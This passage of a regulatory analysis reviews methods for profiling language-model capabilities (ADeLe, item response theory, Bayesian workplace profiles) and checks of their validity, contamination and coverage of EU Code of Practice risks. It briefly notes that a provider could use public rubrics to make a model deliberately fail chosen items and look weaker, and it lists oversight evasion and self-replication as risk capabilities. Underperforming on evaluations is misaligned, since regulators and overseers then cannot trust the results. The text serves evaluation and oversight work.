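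GPT-4o also did the rating. The final battery has 289,944 ratings, one for each item on each scale. Human raters took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on a single scale, so one person would have needed roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours to do the same work.

GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models in the study, which sounds circular. Prunty and colleagues, who use the same technique in their study of workplace tasks, reply that a rating model only applies rubrics that human experts wrote, but they accept that this only partly answers the objection. A regulator could reduce the problem by using a rating model from a developer whose products it is not assessing. Zhou and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, whose weights anyone can download, agreed with human raters almost as well as GPT-4o.

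### From answers to an ability score

The next step is to run a model on the items and mark its answers. Zhou and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. They limited output length and ran OpenAI's o1 at "low" reasoning effort, so o1's profile may understate what it could do with more time.

Most items require several capabilities at once. If a model fails a chemistry question that requires level 2 reasoning and level 5 knowledge, the failure is weak evidence about its reasoning. Items that require only one capability would solve this problem, but they are rare. Testing every combination is also infeasible, since 18 scales with six levels each allow more than 100 trillion. As a compromise, ADeLe uses an item for a scale only if the item has no higher demand on any other scale. The chemistry question would count towards the knowledge score at level 5, but not towards the reasoning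 score at level 2. For knowledge of natural sciences, this rule keeps about 3,800 of the 16,108 items.

For each scale, evaluators then have the percentage of these items that the model answered correctly at each level from 1 to 5. They fit a logistic curve to these five points, an S-shaped line that falls towards zero as demand rises. The ability score is approximately the level at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with an ability of 4 should therefore solve about half of the level 4 items, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

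An official could easily misread "the model has reached level 4" as a pass. The 50% success threshold is low for someone deciding whether to rely on a model, but it may be too high for someone worried about misuse, since an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success.

Zhou and colleagues give the exact definition in the paper's supplement, where ability is the area under the curve from level 0 onwards. Let m be the level at which the curve crosses 50%, and let k be how steeply it falls. The chance of success at demand level x is

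P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x − m)))

and integrating this from zero to infinity gives

ability = ln(1 + e^(km)) / k

When km is large, adding 1 inside the logarithm makes almost no difference. The logarithm is then very close to km, and the ability is very close to m.

| Slope (k) | Level at which success is 50% (m) | Success at level 0 | Ability (area) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 99.8% | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 88% | 4.25 |
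| 1 | 1 | 73% | 1.31 |

For a strong model with a steep curve, the two definitions agree. For a weak model or a flat curve, the area is larger, so a model with an ability of 1.31 can fail half of the level 1 items. Zhou and colleagues use the area partly because it can never be negative, which suits a scale where zero means no ability.

The ability score is more stable than a percentage. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the natural science items correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest items to the test would lower the model's percentage to below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability would stay the same. This solves the problem with Systems A and B, whose average scores depended on the mix of items.

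The ability score is less trustworthy at the top of the scale, because the battery has very few good items at level 5 or above. Zhou and colleagues make every curve come down eventually by assuming that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20, and they give this assumed point half the total weight in the fit. The assumption has fairly little effect on the score of a model that fails most level 5 items. But if a model answers nearly everything correctly, the data only show that its curve falls somewhere beyond level 5, and the assumption largely determines the score. The best models in the study still had success rates well above zero at level 5, and some of their ability scores exceeded 5. A regulator who runs the same battery on a current leading model should therefore ask for the five percentages as well as the ability score.

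Across the 15 models, knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. The reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek's, did better on logic, quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information and, more surprisingly, social cognition. In both Meta's and DeepSeek's families, the largest model was only slightly better than the second largest on nearly every scale. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these results do not describe current models.

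### One model on four "reasoning" benchmarks

DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B is a fairly small model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its much larger R1. Its ADeLe ability scores were 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for inductive reasoning. Zhou and colleagues compared these scores with the demands of four benchmarks whose creators say they test reasoning.

| Benchmark | Typical demands | Model's accuracy |
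|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Quantitative 2, logical 1, inductive 0, and low demands elsewhere | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy (competition mathematics) | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Hard, but otherwise similar | 61.8% |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more knowledge of natural and applied sciences | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | Around 4, and sometimes 5, on some scales | 13.3% |

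The profile helps explain why the model's accuracy varies so much between benchmarks. Accuracy alone could support a claim that the model reasons very well or very badly, depending on the benchmark chosen. The model's abilities are far above what GSM8K requires, but the demands of OlymMATH Hard are close to its limits or beyond them. GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but the model did slightly worse on it, probably because it lacked the scientific knowledge.

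Zhou and colleagues also consider what would happen if the model were weaker at quantitative reasoning. At level 3, its GSM8K accuracy would hardly change, because a typical item requires only level 2. At level 1, its accuracy would drop sharply. A high GSM8K score therefore shows that a model is comfortably above level 2, but not how far above. This makes such a score weak evidence for a developer's claim that a new model is no more capable than an old one.

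The profile explains the order of the results better than it predicts the percentages. The model solved only 13.3% of OlymMATH Hard, although an official who saw abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 might expect it to solve about half of the items with demands of 4. Some of the benchmark's demands reach level 5, and a model has more ways to fail when an item makes several high demands at once. To forecast success on individual items, Zhou and colleagues train a separate program on the items' demand ratings and the model's past results. Predictive validity concerns the accuracy of those forecasts.

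### Item response theory and its dependence on the sample

Psychometricians have an older way to separate ability from difficulty, called item response theory (IRT), which needs no rubrics. Evaluators start with a table of which systems answered which items correctly, and estimate the systems' abilities and the items' difficulties at the same time. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the gap between the two:

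P = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A system whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and a system one point above it has a 73% chance. More elaborate models also estimate how sharply an item separates strong systems from weak ones and how often a system could guess the answer.

The disadvantage for AI is that an item counts as difficult only because the systems in the sample tended to fail it. Suppose three systems have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, with zero set at the group's average, as is common. A year later, evaluators add two stronger systems, which would score 3 and 4 on the old scale, and recalculate. The average rises by 1.4, so the original systems now score −2.4, −1.4 and −0.4, although they have not changed.

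Evaluators can correct a shift like this by keeping some of the same items and systems in both rounds. Changes in the relative difficulty of items are harder to correct. If new models handle long calculations easily but are no better than old ones at recalling obscure facts, the order of difficulty changes, and one ability score can no longer describe old and new models equally well. The method works well in education because human test-takers change much more slowly.

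Zhou and colleagues note that factor analysis is similarly unstable. Two studies conducted only months apart found different numbers of underlying abilities in language models, with one finding three and the other a single general ability, most likely because they sampled different models.

ADeLe avoids part of this problem because it calculates a model's abilities from that model's answers alone, so a rival's better model would not change the score. But the main paper's claim that abilities are completely independent of other tasks is too strong. According to the supplement, the rule for selecting items makes the scores depend on which demands tend to occur together in the battery. A regulator who replaced half of the items might therefore get somewhat different scores for the same model.

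IRT does have practical advantages. It doesn't rely on a language model's judgement of difficulty, and once evaluators know which items are most informative, they can estimate a new system's result from a small subset. However, standard IRT cannot predict success on an item outside the original pool, whereas ADeLe's raters can assign demand levels to a new item before any system has attempted it.

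### Bayesian profiles for workplace tasks

Prunty and colleagues also rate items by demand, but they use every item to estimate all of a system's capabilities together. Their battery has 19,535 items from 22 existing benchmarks. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated the items separately, and the researchers averaged the two sets of ratings.

The researchers began with 18 capabilities and ended with eight. They dropped attention and remembering to carry out plans because the two raters disagreed too much about them. They then merged the other 16 into eight composites, because difficult items tend to require many capabilities at once and the researchers could not separate them all with the data they had. A regulator who commissions a long list of capabilities and has to rely on existing benchmarks may also have to shorten it.

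For each capability that an item requires, the method calculates a margin, which is the system's capability minus the item's demand. For example, a system that exceeds an item's knowledge demand by 3 but falls short of its planning demand by 1 has margins of 3 and −1. The method then has to combine the margins into one chance of success.

| How the capabilities combine | Combined margin | Chance of success |
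|---|---|---|
| Strengths make up for weaknesses (average) | +1 | 73% |
| Soft minimum | −0.33 | 42% |
| The weakest capability decides | −1 | 27% |

Prunty and colleagues use the soft minimum, which leans towards the weakest capability without ignoring the others:

combined margin = −(1/τ) × ln(average of e^(−τ × margin))

As the number τ (tau) approaches zero, the formula becomes the plain average, and as τ grows, it approaches the weakest margin. The example uses a τ of 1, as Prunty and colleagues do. They also add a constant, the intercept, that raises or lowers the chance of success on every item. The example sets it to zero.

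The method is Bayesian. It starts with a broad assumption about each capability and revises it based on the system's answers. It produces a range of plausible values for each capability, with a wider range where the items provide little evidence.

Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated systems whose capabilities they had set themselves. With τ at 1, the correlation between the true and estimated values was at least 0.76 for every composite, but it was as low as 0.61 with plain averages. However, they used the same rule to generate the simulated answers and to analyse them so, as they acknowledge, the test cannot establish that real AI systems combine capabilities in this way.

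When Prunty and colleagues estimated a separate intercept for each system in the simulation, they recovered the shape of its profile well (a correlation of 0.92) but not its overall level (0.12). Raising every capability by one point and lowering the intercept by one point leaves the predictions unchanged, so a single system's answers are not enough to determine its overall level. When they analysed the systems together with a shared intercept, the correlation for overall level rose to 0.98. This matters for Article 3(64) because a provider that submits this kind of profile for its own model alone could show that the model is better at language than at planning, but not that it trails the most advanced models.

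The six real systems were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and o4-mini. Their average results were as follows.

| Composite capability | Estimated capability | Accuracy on items that require it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts) | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Integrating and controlling information | 3.70 | 58.8% |
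| Episodic memory (events) | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 56.8% |
| Object permanence | 0.29 | 45.8% |

Accuracy was nearly the same for semantic memory and planning, but their capability estimates differ by 3.6 points. Nearly every item requires both capabilities, so the difference is inferred from which items the systems failed, and the estimates depend heavily on the demand ratings and the pooling rule. The semantic memory estimate is also an extrapolation, because it is higher than the demand of any item in the battery.

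Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from early 2026, had the highest average capability at 3.70, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 3.38. The other four systems scored between about 2.6 and 2.9. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead was widest in planning, where it scored 4.25 and the next best system scored 2.37. These profiles are more recent than those in the ADeLe paper, but they are not a fair comparison of Google and OpenAI, because all three OpenAI systems are small versions.

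To connect the profiles with jobs, Prunty and colleagues asked employees to choose the five most important capabilities for each of their main activities and divide 100 points among those five. They used the points as weights to calculate how well each system suited 18 work activities, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all of them. The results rank the systems but don't give their probabilities of success, because the employees rated how important each capability was, not how much of it the work required. A regulator who adapted the survey to risks would face the same limit. Experts might agree that planning is essential to a cyberattack without establishing what level of planning the attack requires.

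### Data, access and cost

| | ADeLe | Item response theory | Prunty and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items for each system | 16,108, or 6,179 in a shorter version | A small subset may be enough once difficulties are known | 19,535 |
| Demand ratings | 18 per item, by a language model | None | 18 per item, by each of two language models |
| Results from other systems | Not needed | Needed for many systems, item by item | Needed to compare overall levels |
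| Access to the model | Submitting items and reading answers | The same, or existing results for each item | Submitting items and reading answers |

None of these methods requires a model's weights, but they all need more than published benchmark percentages. If a provider wants to rely on its own tests, the regulator should ask for the test items and the model's result on each one.

Testing the system accounts for most of the cost of an ADeLe profile. Zhou and colleagues estimate that testing takes a few hours of processing on a specialised chip for a small model, and hundreds or thousands of hours for a large one. They let reasoning models produce up to 16,384 tokens (word fragments) per item, or at most 264 million tokens for the whole battery. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that maximum would cost about $2,600. A current model that reasons for longer could cost several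 times as much, but that would still be a small sum for a regulator. The shorter version cuts the cost by about two-thirds with a slight loss of precision, but they recommend the full battery for final results.

Rating a new benchmark with existing rubrics takes a few hours to a few days of expert time. Writing new rubrics takes more work, because it requires experts from several fields and repeated trials. The main difficulty with item response theory is getting results for enough systems on the same items, which may mean asking rival developers to cooperate or testing all their models. Prunty and colleagues' method also needs a comparison group, but a smaller one, and their code, rubrics and ratings are public. Their survey took each employee about 30 minutes.

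Zhou and colleagues warn that a malicious provider who wants a low score could use the public rubrics to choose which items its model should fail, and so produce a believable profile of a weaker model. Developers can also train on public items, deliberately or not. A regulator who expects to act on a profile should therefore pay for a set of private items, rate them with the public rubrics, and check whether the model's abilities on the public and private sets agree.

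## Checking that the scores measure the capabilities they name

A contractor can follow every step of a profiling method and still mislabel a score. To catch this, a regulator should check what the items require, how reliable the demand ratings are, whether the listed capabilities are really separate, whether the results forecast success on new tasks, and whether the model has seen the items before. It makes sense to check what the items require first, because that check is the cheapest and published benchmarks do badly on it.

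### What the items require

Zhou and colleagues propose two tests of a benchmark's content, both based on ADeLe's demand ratings. A benchmark is sensitive to a capability if its items' demands for that capability average at least level 2 and have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of at least 1. If every item requires level 3 reasoning, the average is high enough but the standard deviation is 0, so the benchmark can only show whether a model is above or below about level 3. Items spread evenly from level 1 to level 5 would pass, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. A benchmark is specific if the average demand is below level 2 for everything its creators did not intend to measure.

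None of the 20 benchmarks in ADeLe passed both tests. Five were sensitive to at least one capability their creators named, nine were sensitive only to something else, and six were not sensitive to anything.

| Benchmark | What its creators say it measures | What it is sensitive to | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation knowledge, extracting patient details, arithmetic | Attention and scanning | 88.0% |
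| LSAT (law school admission) | Analytical and logical reasoning, reading comprehension | Everyday knowledge, social sciences | 81.6% |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about when events happened | Everyday knowledge | 89.0% |
| OmniMath | Olympiad-level mathematical reasoning | Logical reasoning, abstraction, attention, identifying relevant information | 34.4% |
| GRE & GMAT (graduate admission) | Mathematics | Nothing | 95.6% |

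MedCalcBench tests whether models can work out medical quantities such as dosages and risk scores. GPT-4o scored 88%, but this is weak evidence that it is good at medical calculation. The items required too little medical knowledge and arithmetic, or amounts that were too similar, to show much about those abilities. They varied more in how much attention and scanning they required, so the score mostly shows whether a model can find the relevant details in the text.

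The verdict on MedCalcBench is debatable. Its creators say that it tests, among other things, whether a model can extract patient details, which is arguably the same as attention and scanning. Zhou and colleagues instead matched the creators' claims to quantitative reasoning and knowledge of the natural and formal sciences. The average demand for attention was also exactly at the cut-off of 2.0. A regulator should ask who translated a benchmark's stated purpose into the profile's terms, and whether another reasonable translation would change the result.

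The specificity test is very strict, because hard problems usually require several things at once. For example, the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad require reasoning at levels 4 to 5, but they also require about as much mathematical knowledge, and they are long and unusual. Zhou and colleagues still describe the contest's specificity for reasoning as good, so they do not always apply their own cut-off. They also acknowledge that it is difficult to write items that require level 4 or 5 reasoning and little else. A benchmark that fails the specificity test may still contain good items, but its average score should not be used as a measure of one capability.

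Mislabelling can make a model look better or worse than it is. Developers often cite GPQA Diamond, the harder part of a set of expert science questions, as evidence of reasoning. Its items require more knowledge than the rest of GPQA but slightly less reasoning. In the other direction, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) tested models on puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi. When the models' performance collapsed on larger versions, the paper concluded that they could not really reason. According to the ADeLe ratings, adding discs mostly increases the volume of work, while the reasoning demands stay around the middle of the scale. The models may have failed because the puzzles required too many steps, even though no single step was especially hard.

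Wider reviews have found similar problems without using ADeLe. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found weaknesses in definitions, tasks and scoring that undermine claims based on the results. The Joint Research Centre's review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson and colleagues, 2025), also covers construct validity. Carro and colleagues cite this review for the point that although a ranking is easy to act on, knowing when and why models fail is often much more important.

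Each score in a profile needs the same check, because the number of usable items varies widely. In ADeLe, the social cognition scores of OpenAI's models depend on 343 items, only 13 of them at level 5, whereas their applied science scores depend on about 7,000. Across models, the 95% confidence interval for success at level 5 averaged 17 percentage points wide for social cognition and 2 for applied sciences, but the two scores would look equally reliable on a chart of the profile.

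### Exams written for people

Some of the benchmarks in ADeLe are human admission tests, and they show why a model's exam results are hard to interpret. GPT-4o answered 98.3% of the SAT items and 95.6% of the GRE and GMAT items correctly. AI researchers use the SAT items to test critical thinking, problem-solving and analytical skills, but the items were not sensitive to any of these. The LSAT items were not sensitive to logical reasoning either.

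The LSAT is still useful to law schools because decades of evidence about human applicants support it, but no such evidence exists for a language model. Prunty and colleagues' warning about familiar test items is another reason for caution, as are the psychology experiments that did not work as intended in Hou and colleagues' study.

A regulator can still accept human test items as part of a profile if someone has rated their demands and shown that they work for models. But it should not interpret a model's score as it would a person's. Passing the bar exam is evidence that a person is ready to practise law because we can assume other things about that person that we can't assume about a model.

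### Who rates the demands

ADeLe relies on GPT-4o's ratings of how much of each capability an item requires, so a regulator needs to know whether people would rate the items similarly. Zhou and colleagues tested this with five raters, all of whom co-wrote the paper. They sampled 50 items for each of the 18 scales, and three of the five rated each item independently. The raters then discussed items on which they differed by two levels or more and settled smaller differences by majority vote. The researchers compared the resulting consensus with GPT-4o's ratings.

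They measured agreement with an index called r_WG, which compares the variance of the ratings with the variance expected if raters chose levels at random. For a scale with six levels, the formula is

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings / 2.92)

The index is 0.89 if three people rate an item 3, 3 and 4, and 0.66 if they rate it 2, 3 and 4. Researchers generally consider anything above 0.7 good.

| Agreement between | Average | Lowest scale | Highest scale |
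|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters, before discussion | 0.83 | 0.70 (social sciences) | 0.91 |
| Human consensus and GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.75 (applied sciences) | 0.94 |
| Human consensus and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.67 (formal sciences) | 0.96 |
| Human consensus and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model | 0.74 | 0.54 (formal sciences) | 0.91 |

These are good results for the larger models, but they don't show that the ratings are correct. Even with an average of 0.83, the human ratings of an item typically varied by about 0.7 of a level. The raters reported misunderstanding some terms, lacking the expertise to judge the hardest items, and getting tired. Cultural differences also affected some knowledge ratings. The raters belonged to the team behind the method, so outsiders using only the published rubrics might agree less.

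Easy cases also raise the figures. For social cognition, both the humans and GPT-4o placed about half of the sampled items at level 0. These ratings are useful evidence that both can recognise when a chemistry question doesn't involve other people's beliefs, but a regulator is more interested in whether they can tell level 3 from level 4.

When GPT-4o made large errors, it usually rated demands too high. For each item's highest demand, Zhou and colleagues report no cases in which GPT-4o's rating was two or more levels below the human consensus, but several in which it was two or more levels above. For example, GPT-4o rated a question about the results of fertilisation 4 for applied science knowledge, while the humans rated it 0. Overrated items would make every model look more able than it is, but would distort comparisons between models less.

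GPT-4o rated the items, took the test and was one of two models that graded the answers. Carro and colleagues recommend that a model that judges answers ideally not be the one under evaluation or from the same family, because it may favour its own output. Zhou and colleagues reduced this risk by using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from a different developer, as the second grader. In a manual check of 100 gradings, 98 were correct.

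They also looked at whether GPT-4o tended to misrate the items that it failed. The average correlation across scales was close to zero, at −0.06, but the values ranged from −0.35 for attention to 0.38 for applied sciences, each based on only about 50 items. The safest course for a regulator is to have a second model from another developer rate the items, then recalculate the profile and see whether any conclusion changes. The regulator should also pay a few people from outside the project to rate a sample, concentrating on items near the levels that matter for the decision.

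### Whether a profile adds anything to one score

Two capabilities with different names can be almost impossible to tell apart with the items available. In ADeLe, items that require a lot of abstraction also tend to require a lot of logical reasoning and critical thinking, with both correlations above 0.8 (1 would mean that the demands always rise together). All other pairs of scales have correlations of 0.8 or below. Better item selection could reduce the two high correlations.

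Correlations between the models' own abilities are a more serious problem for profiles, because better test items may not remove them. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used factor analysis and found three factors, which it interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found only one general factor. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) also broke benchmark results down into underlying components and used them to predict how new models from known families would perform.

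If models that are good at one task are nearly always good at the others, a regulator could save money by using a single score. This is reasonable for ranking ordinary models, because a larger model trained on more data tends to improve at most tasks, so an overall score will usually rank it correctly.

One good reply from Zhou and colleagues is that the factors depend on which models are in the sample, which is probably why one study found three factors and another found only one.

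Another reply is that a factor can only appear if the models differ on it. Before reasoning models such as o1, scales for reasoning may not have separated language models very well, and an analyst could have dropped them as redundant. The new models made those scales much more informative. A regulator who had kept only the general factor would have seen that scores had risen, but not that reasoning had risen most.

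Some evidence also suggests that different model families fail for different reasons, which an overall score would not show. When Zhou and colleagues trained programs to predict each family's results, how much logical reasoning a task required was the second most useful predictor for Meta's models but was not in the top ten for DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models.

These replies show that a profile could add something, but not that any particular profile does. The most direct test is whether the extra scales improve forecasts.

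### Forecasting results on new tasks

Forecasts can be good or bad in two ways. One is how well they separate the items a model will solve from those it will fail. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the forecast gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item the model solved than to a randomly chosen item it failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. An AUROC of 0.84 does not mean that 84% of the forecasts were correct.

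The other measure is calibration error, which is the average gap between forecast and actual success rates. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 items an 80% chance of success, and the model solves 70% of them. The forecaster gives another 300 items a 30% chance, and the model solves 32%. The gaps are 10 and 2 percentage points. Weighted by the number of items, they average 4 points, so the calibration error is 0.04.

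A regulator needs both the calibration error and the AUROC. GPT-4o solved 71% of ADeLe's items, so a forecast that gave every item a 71% chance of being solved would have a calibration error close to zero. Its AUROC would be only 0.5, because it would not separate the items GPT-4o was likely to fail from the rest.

Zhou and colleagues trained a forecasting program for each model and tested the programs on unused items from familiar tasks, and on whole tasks and benchmarks left out of the training. They also tried giving the programs less information.

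| Information about each item | Familiar tasks (AUROC) | New tasks (AUROC) | New benchmarks (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only atypicality, volume and how hard the answer is to guess | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| The six most informative ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| All 18 demand ratings, plus how hard the answer is to guess | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

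Predictions based on all the demand ratings had a calibration error of 0.01 on familiar tasks, 0.02 on new tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks. A language model trained on the text of the questions matched their AUROC of 0.84 on familiar tasks, but its calibration was worse, and it fell further behind on unfamiliar material. This is good evidence that the demand ratings capture something general about difficulty.

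The results also support a shorter list of capabilities. On new benchmarks, all the ratings together were only 0.05 better than one overall difficulty rating, and six of them did almost as well as the full set. About six well-chosen scales would probably be enough for a regulator who mainly wants forecasts. But they are hard to choose, because the most useful scales differed between model families and others may be more useful for next year's models.

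A more basic limitation is that these forecasts do not use the capability profile, because the programs learn directly from the demand ratings and the model's past answers. Zhou and colleagues also tried a simple formula that does use the profile. For each scale, it converts the gap between the model's ability and the item's demand into a probability, as the Rasch model does. It then averages the probabilities across the scales, along with a value for how easy the answer is to guess. For example, an ability of 4.5 against a demand of 2 gives 92%, and an ability of 4.3 against a demand of 5 gives 33%. Their geometric mean, which gives extra influence to low values, is 55%. The best version of the formula used an average that gives low values slightly less influence. It had an AUROC of 0.76 and a calibration error of 0.11, apparently on the same items that had produced the profiles. A provider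 who cites 0.84 as the predictive validity of its capability profile is therefore citing the wrong result, since the forecasts that scored 0.84 did not use the profile.

The averages also obscure weaker forecasts for o1, the strongest model in the study. When DeepSeek-V3 rated the items, the AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.67 for o1, compared with 0.80 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard items, since a model that solves nearly everything provides few failures for training a forecaster. Current leading models are far stronger than o1, so without harder items the forecasts would probably be worse for the models that the EU AI Act is most concerned with.

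The "new" benchmarks in this test were text questions with clear answers, like the rest of the battery. ADeLe's success on them does not show that it can forecast whether a model will complete a week of laboratory planning or break into a computer network. A regulator who needs such forecasts should ask the evaluator to submit probabilities for a set of relevant tasks before the model attempts them, one set based on the full profile and another based on a single overall score. If the profile predicts no better than the single score, the regulator has little reason to pay for it.

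### Items the model has seen before

If a test question was in a model's training data, the model may reproduce the answer from memory, and its score will then overstate its ability. Evaluators call this contamination. The models in Zhou and colleagues' study had limited opportunity to train on ADeLe's newest items, but a model released in 2026 could have been trained on all of them.

ADeLe's atypicality rating helps a little. Zhou and colleagues suggest, for example, that the SAT items are saturated partly because they are familiar. But the rating is based on a question's wording, not the model's training data, so it can be high for a question that has been copied across the internet and low for one that was never published. Unusual items also tend to be demanding in other ways, so a model may do worse on them simply because they are harder.

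Fresh questions are better, provided that the evaluator compares them with older questions of similar difficulty. All but one of the models first tested on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad scored 20% or less, even though models were getting high marks on older mathematics benchmarks. MATH500, one of those benchmarks, mostly requires reasoning at levels 2 to 3, compared with 4 to 5 for the Olympiad, so much of the gap could be due to difficulty rather than memorisation.

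Comparing private and public items is fairer if the evaluator matches them by demand level and also tests a model that predates the public items.

| | Public items, level 4 | Private items, level 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| Older model | 50% | 48% | 2 points |

The older model's small drop shows that the private items are only slightly harder, so about 23 points of the new model's drop probably come from having seen the public items or close copies. If both models had dropped by 25 points, the more likely explanation would be that the private items were harder than their ratings suggested.

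A model's scores could match on both sets and still overstate its capability. The developer might have trained it on thousands of questions in the same format, which would raise both scores without making the model much better at anything else. The private set should therefore include some items that test the same capability in a different way. The regulator should also ask the provider which benchmarks it removed from the training data and how it searched for reworded copies.

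### What would count as failing

Only some of these limits come from published research. The others are judgements that a regulator could adjust to the seriousness of the decision.

- The items fail if their demands for the named capability average below level 2 or have a standard deviation below 1. A benchmark's overall score also fails as a measure of one capability if its items make substantial demands on others.
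- The ratings fail if agreement with human raters is below 0.7 on any scale that matters to the decision, if nobody outside the project has checked a sample, or if replacing the rating model changes the conclusion.
- Two capabilities fail as separate entries if their demands have a correlation above 0.8 and the evaluator cannot point to enough items that require one without the other. The evaluator should merge them.
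- The forecasts fail if a single overall score predicts results on new, relevant tasks just as well, or if the calibration error is large enough to change the decision.
- The contamination check fails if the model does clearly worse on private items than on public ones with the same demands, and an older model does not. It also fails if the provider relied entirely on public items and cannot show what it kept out of training.

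## Checking that the profile covers the risks that matter

A profile can measure every capability it lists correctly and still leave out the danger that worries an official. None of the cognitive frameworks has a scale for breaking into computer networks or for helping someone make a weapon. The official has to work out which entries are relevant to such a danger and find other evidence for whatever the profile doesn't cover.

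### From a hazard to a list of tests

Zhou and colleagues explained one model's results on four benchmarks by comparing the benchmarks' demands with the model's abilities. A regulator could use the same comparison to decide which dangers to investigate first. Specialists would describe a hazardous kind of project in general terms and divide it into smaller tasks. Raters would then use the rubrics to rate each task's demands, and the evaluator would compare those demands with the model's profile. Suppose they did this for one stage of such a project and got these invented figures.

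| Scale | Demand of the task | Model C's ability | Model D's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of applied sciences | 4 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Identifying relevant information | 3 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Knowing what one does and does not know | 3 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

Model C meets every demand, so the regulator should commission specialised tests for this hazard. Model D falls short only in knowledge. This is a weak reason to dismiss it, because a search tool or extra training on scientific texts might close the gap. The sensible next step is to test it with a search tool.

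Regulators should set the cut-off for ordering tests well below the task's demands, because a model can solve some items above its ability score. A model whose curve has a slope of 1.5 solves about 18% of items one level above its score. Even a low success rate can matter. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, someone who can make 20 independent attempts and can tell when one has worked has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

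ADeLe's forecasts have been tested only on benchmark questions, so a match between a task's demands and a model's abilities is a good reason to run a test but doesn't show how likely harm is.

The safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits providers to run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points they define, such as a certain amount of training compute or a change in who can use the model. Depending on the results, providers broaden or deepen the assessment. These early evaluations don't have to meet the Code's full standards of rigour, so screening with an automated profile could qualify.

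A profile could also help an official check a claim that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets three conditions for treating a model as "similarly safe or safer". One is that its scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are at most negligibly higher than a safe reference model's. As with GSM8K, similar scores on easy items would be weak evidence for the claim.

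### What the Code lists

The Code names four systemic risks that providers who sign it must always consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

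The Code also lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other factors as potential sources of systemic risk. The capabilities overlap only partly with those in the cognitive frameworks. The matches in this table are judgements, since neither the Code nor the frameworks provide them.

| Capability in the Code | Nearest entries in cognitive frameworks | What those entries miss |
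|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber | Logical reasoning, knowledge of formal and applied sciences | Finding and exploiting weaknesses in working systems |
| CBRN and other weapons | Knowledge of natural and applied sciences | Narrow specialist knowledge and practical skill |
| Serious infringement of fundamental rights | None | The whole capability |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | Social cognition, verbal expression | Whether people change their beliefs or behaviour |
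| Autonomous operation | Executive functions | Long work without supervision |
| Learning new tasks | Learning | Learning that continues after release |
| Long-horizon planning, forecasting and strategy | Planning | Plans that take days or weeks to carry out |
| Self-reasoning | Metacognition | Whether the model knows that it is being tested |
| Evading human oversight | None | The whole capability |
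| Self-replication and self-improvement | None | The whole capability |
| Automating AI research | Reasoning, knowledge of formal sciences | Designing and running experiments |
| Processing several modalities (text, images, audio) | Perception, visual and auditory processing | Little, if the tests use real images and sound |
| Using tools, including computers | Generation of computer actions | Completing a job in ordinary software |
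| Controlling physical systems | Manipulation and robotic intelligence | How a particular model performs with particular equipment |

No single framework covers every entry in the middle column. ADeLe, for example, has no scales for planning or memory. Zhou and colleagues also dropped abilities, such as auditory processing, that they did not consider applicable to language models. An ADeLe profile would give an official no direct evidence on at least half of the capabilities listed in the Code.

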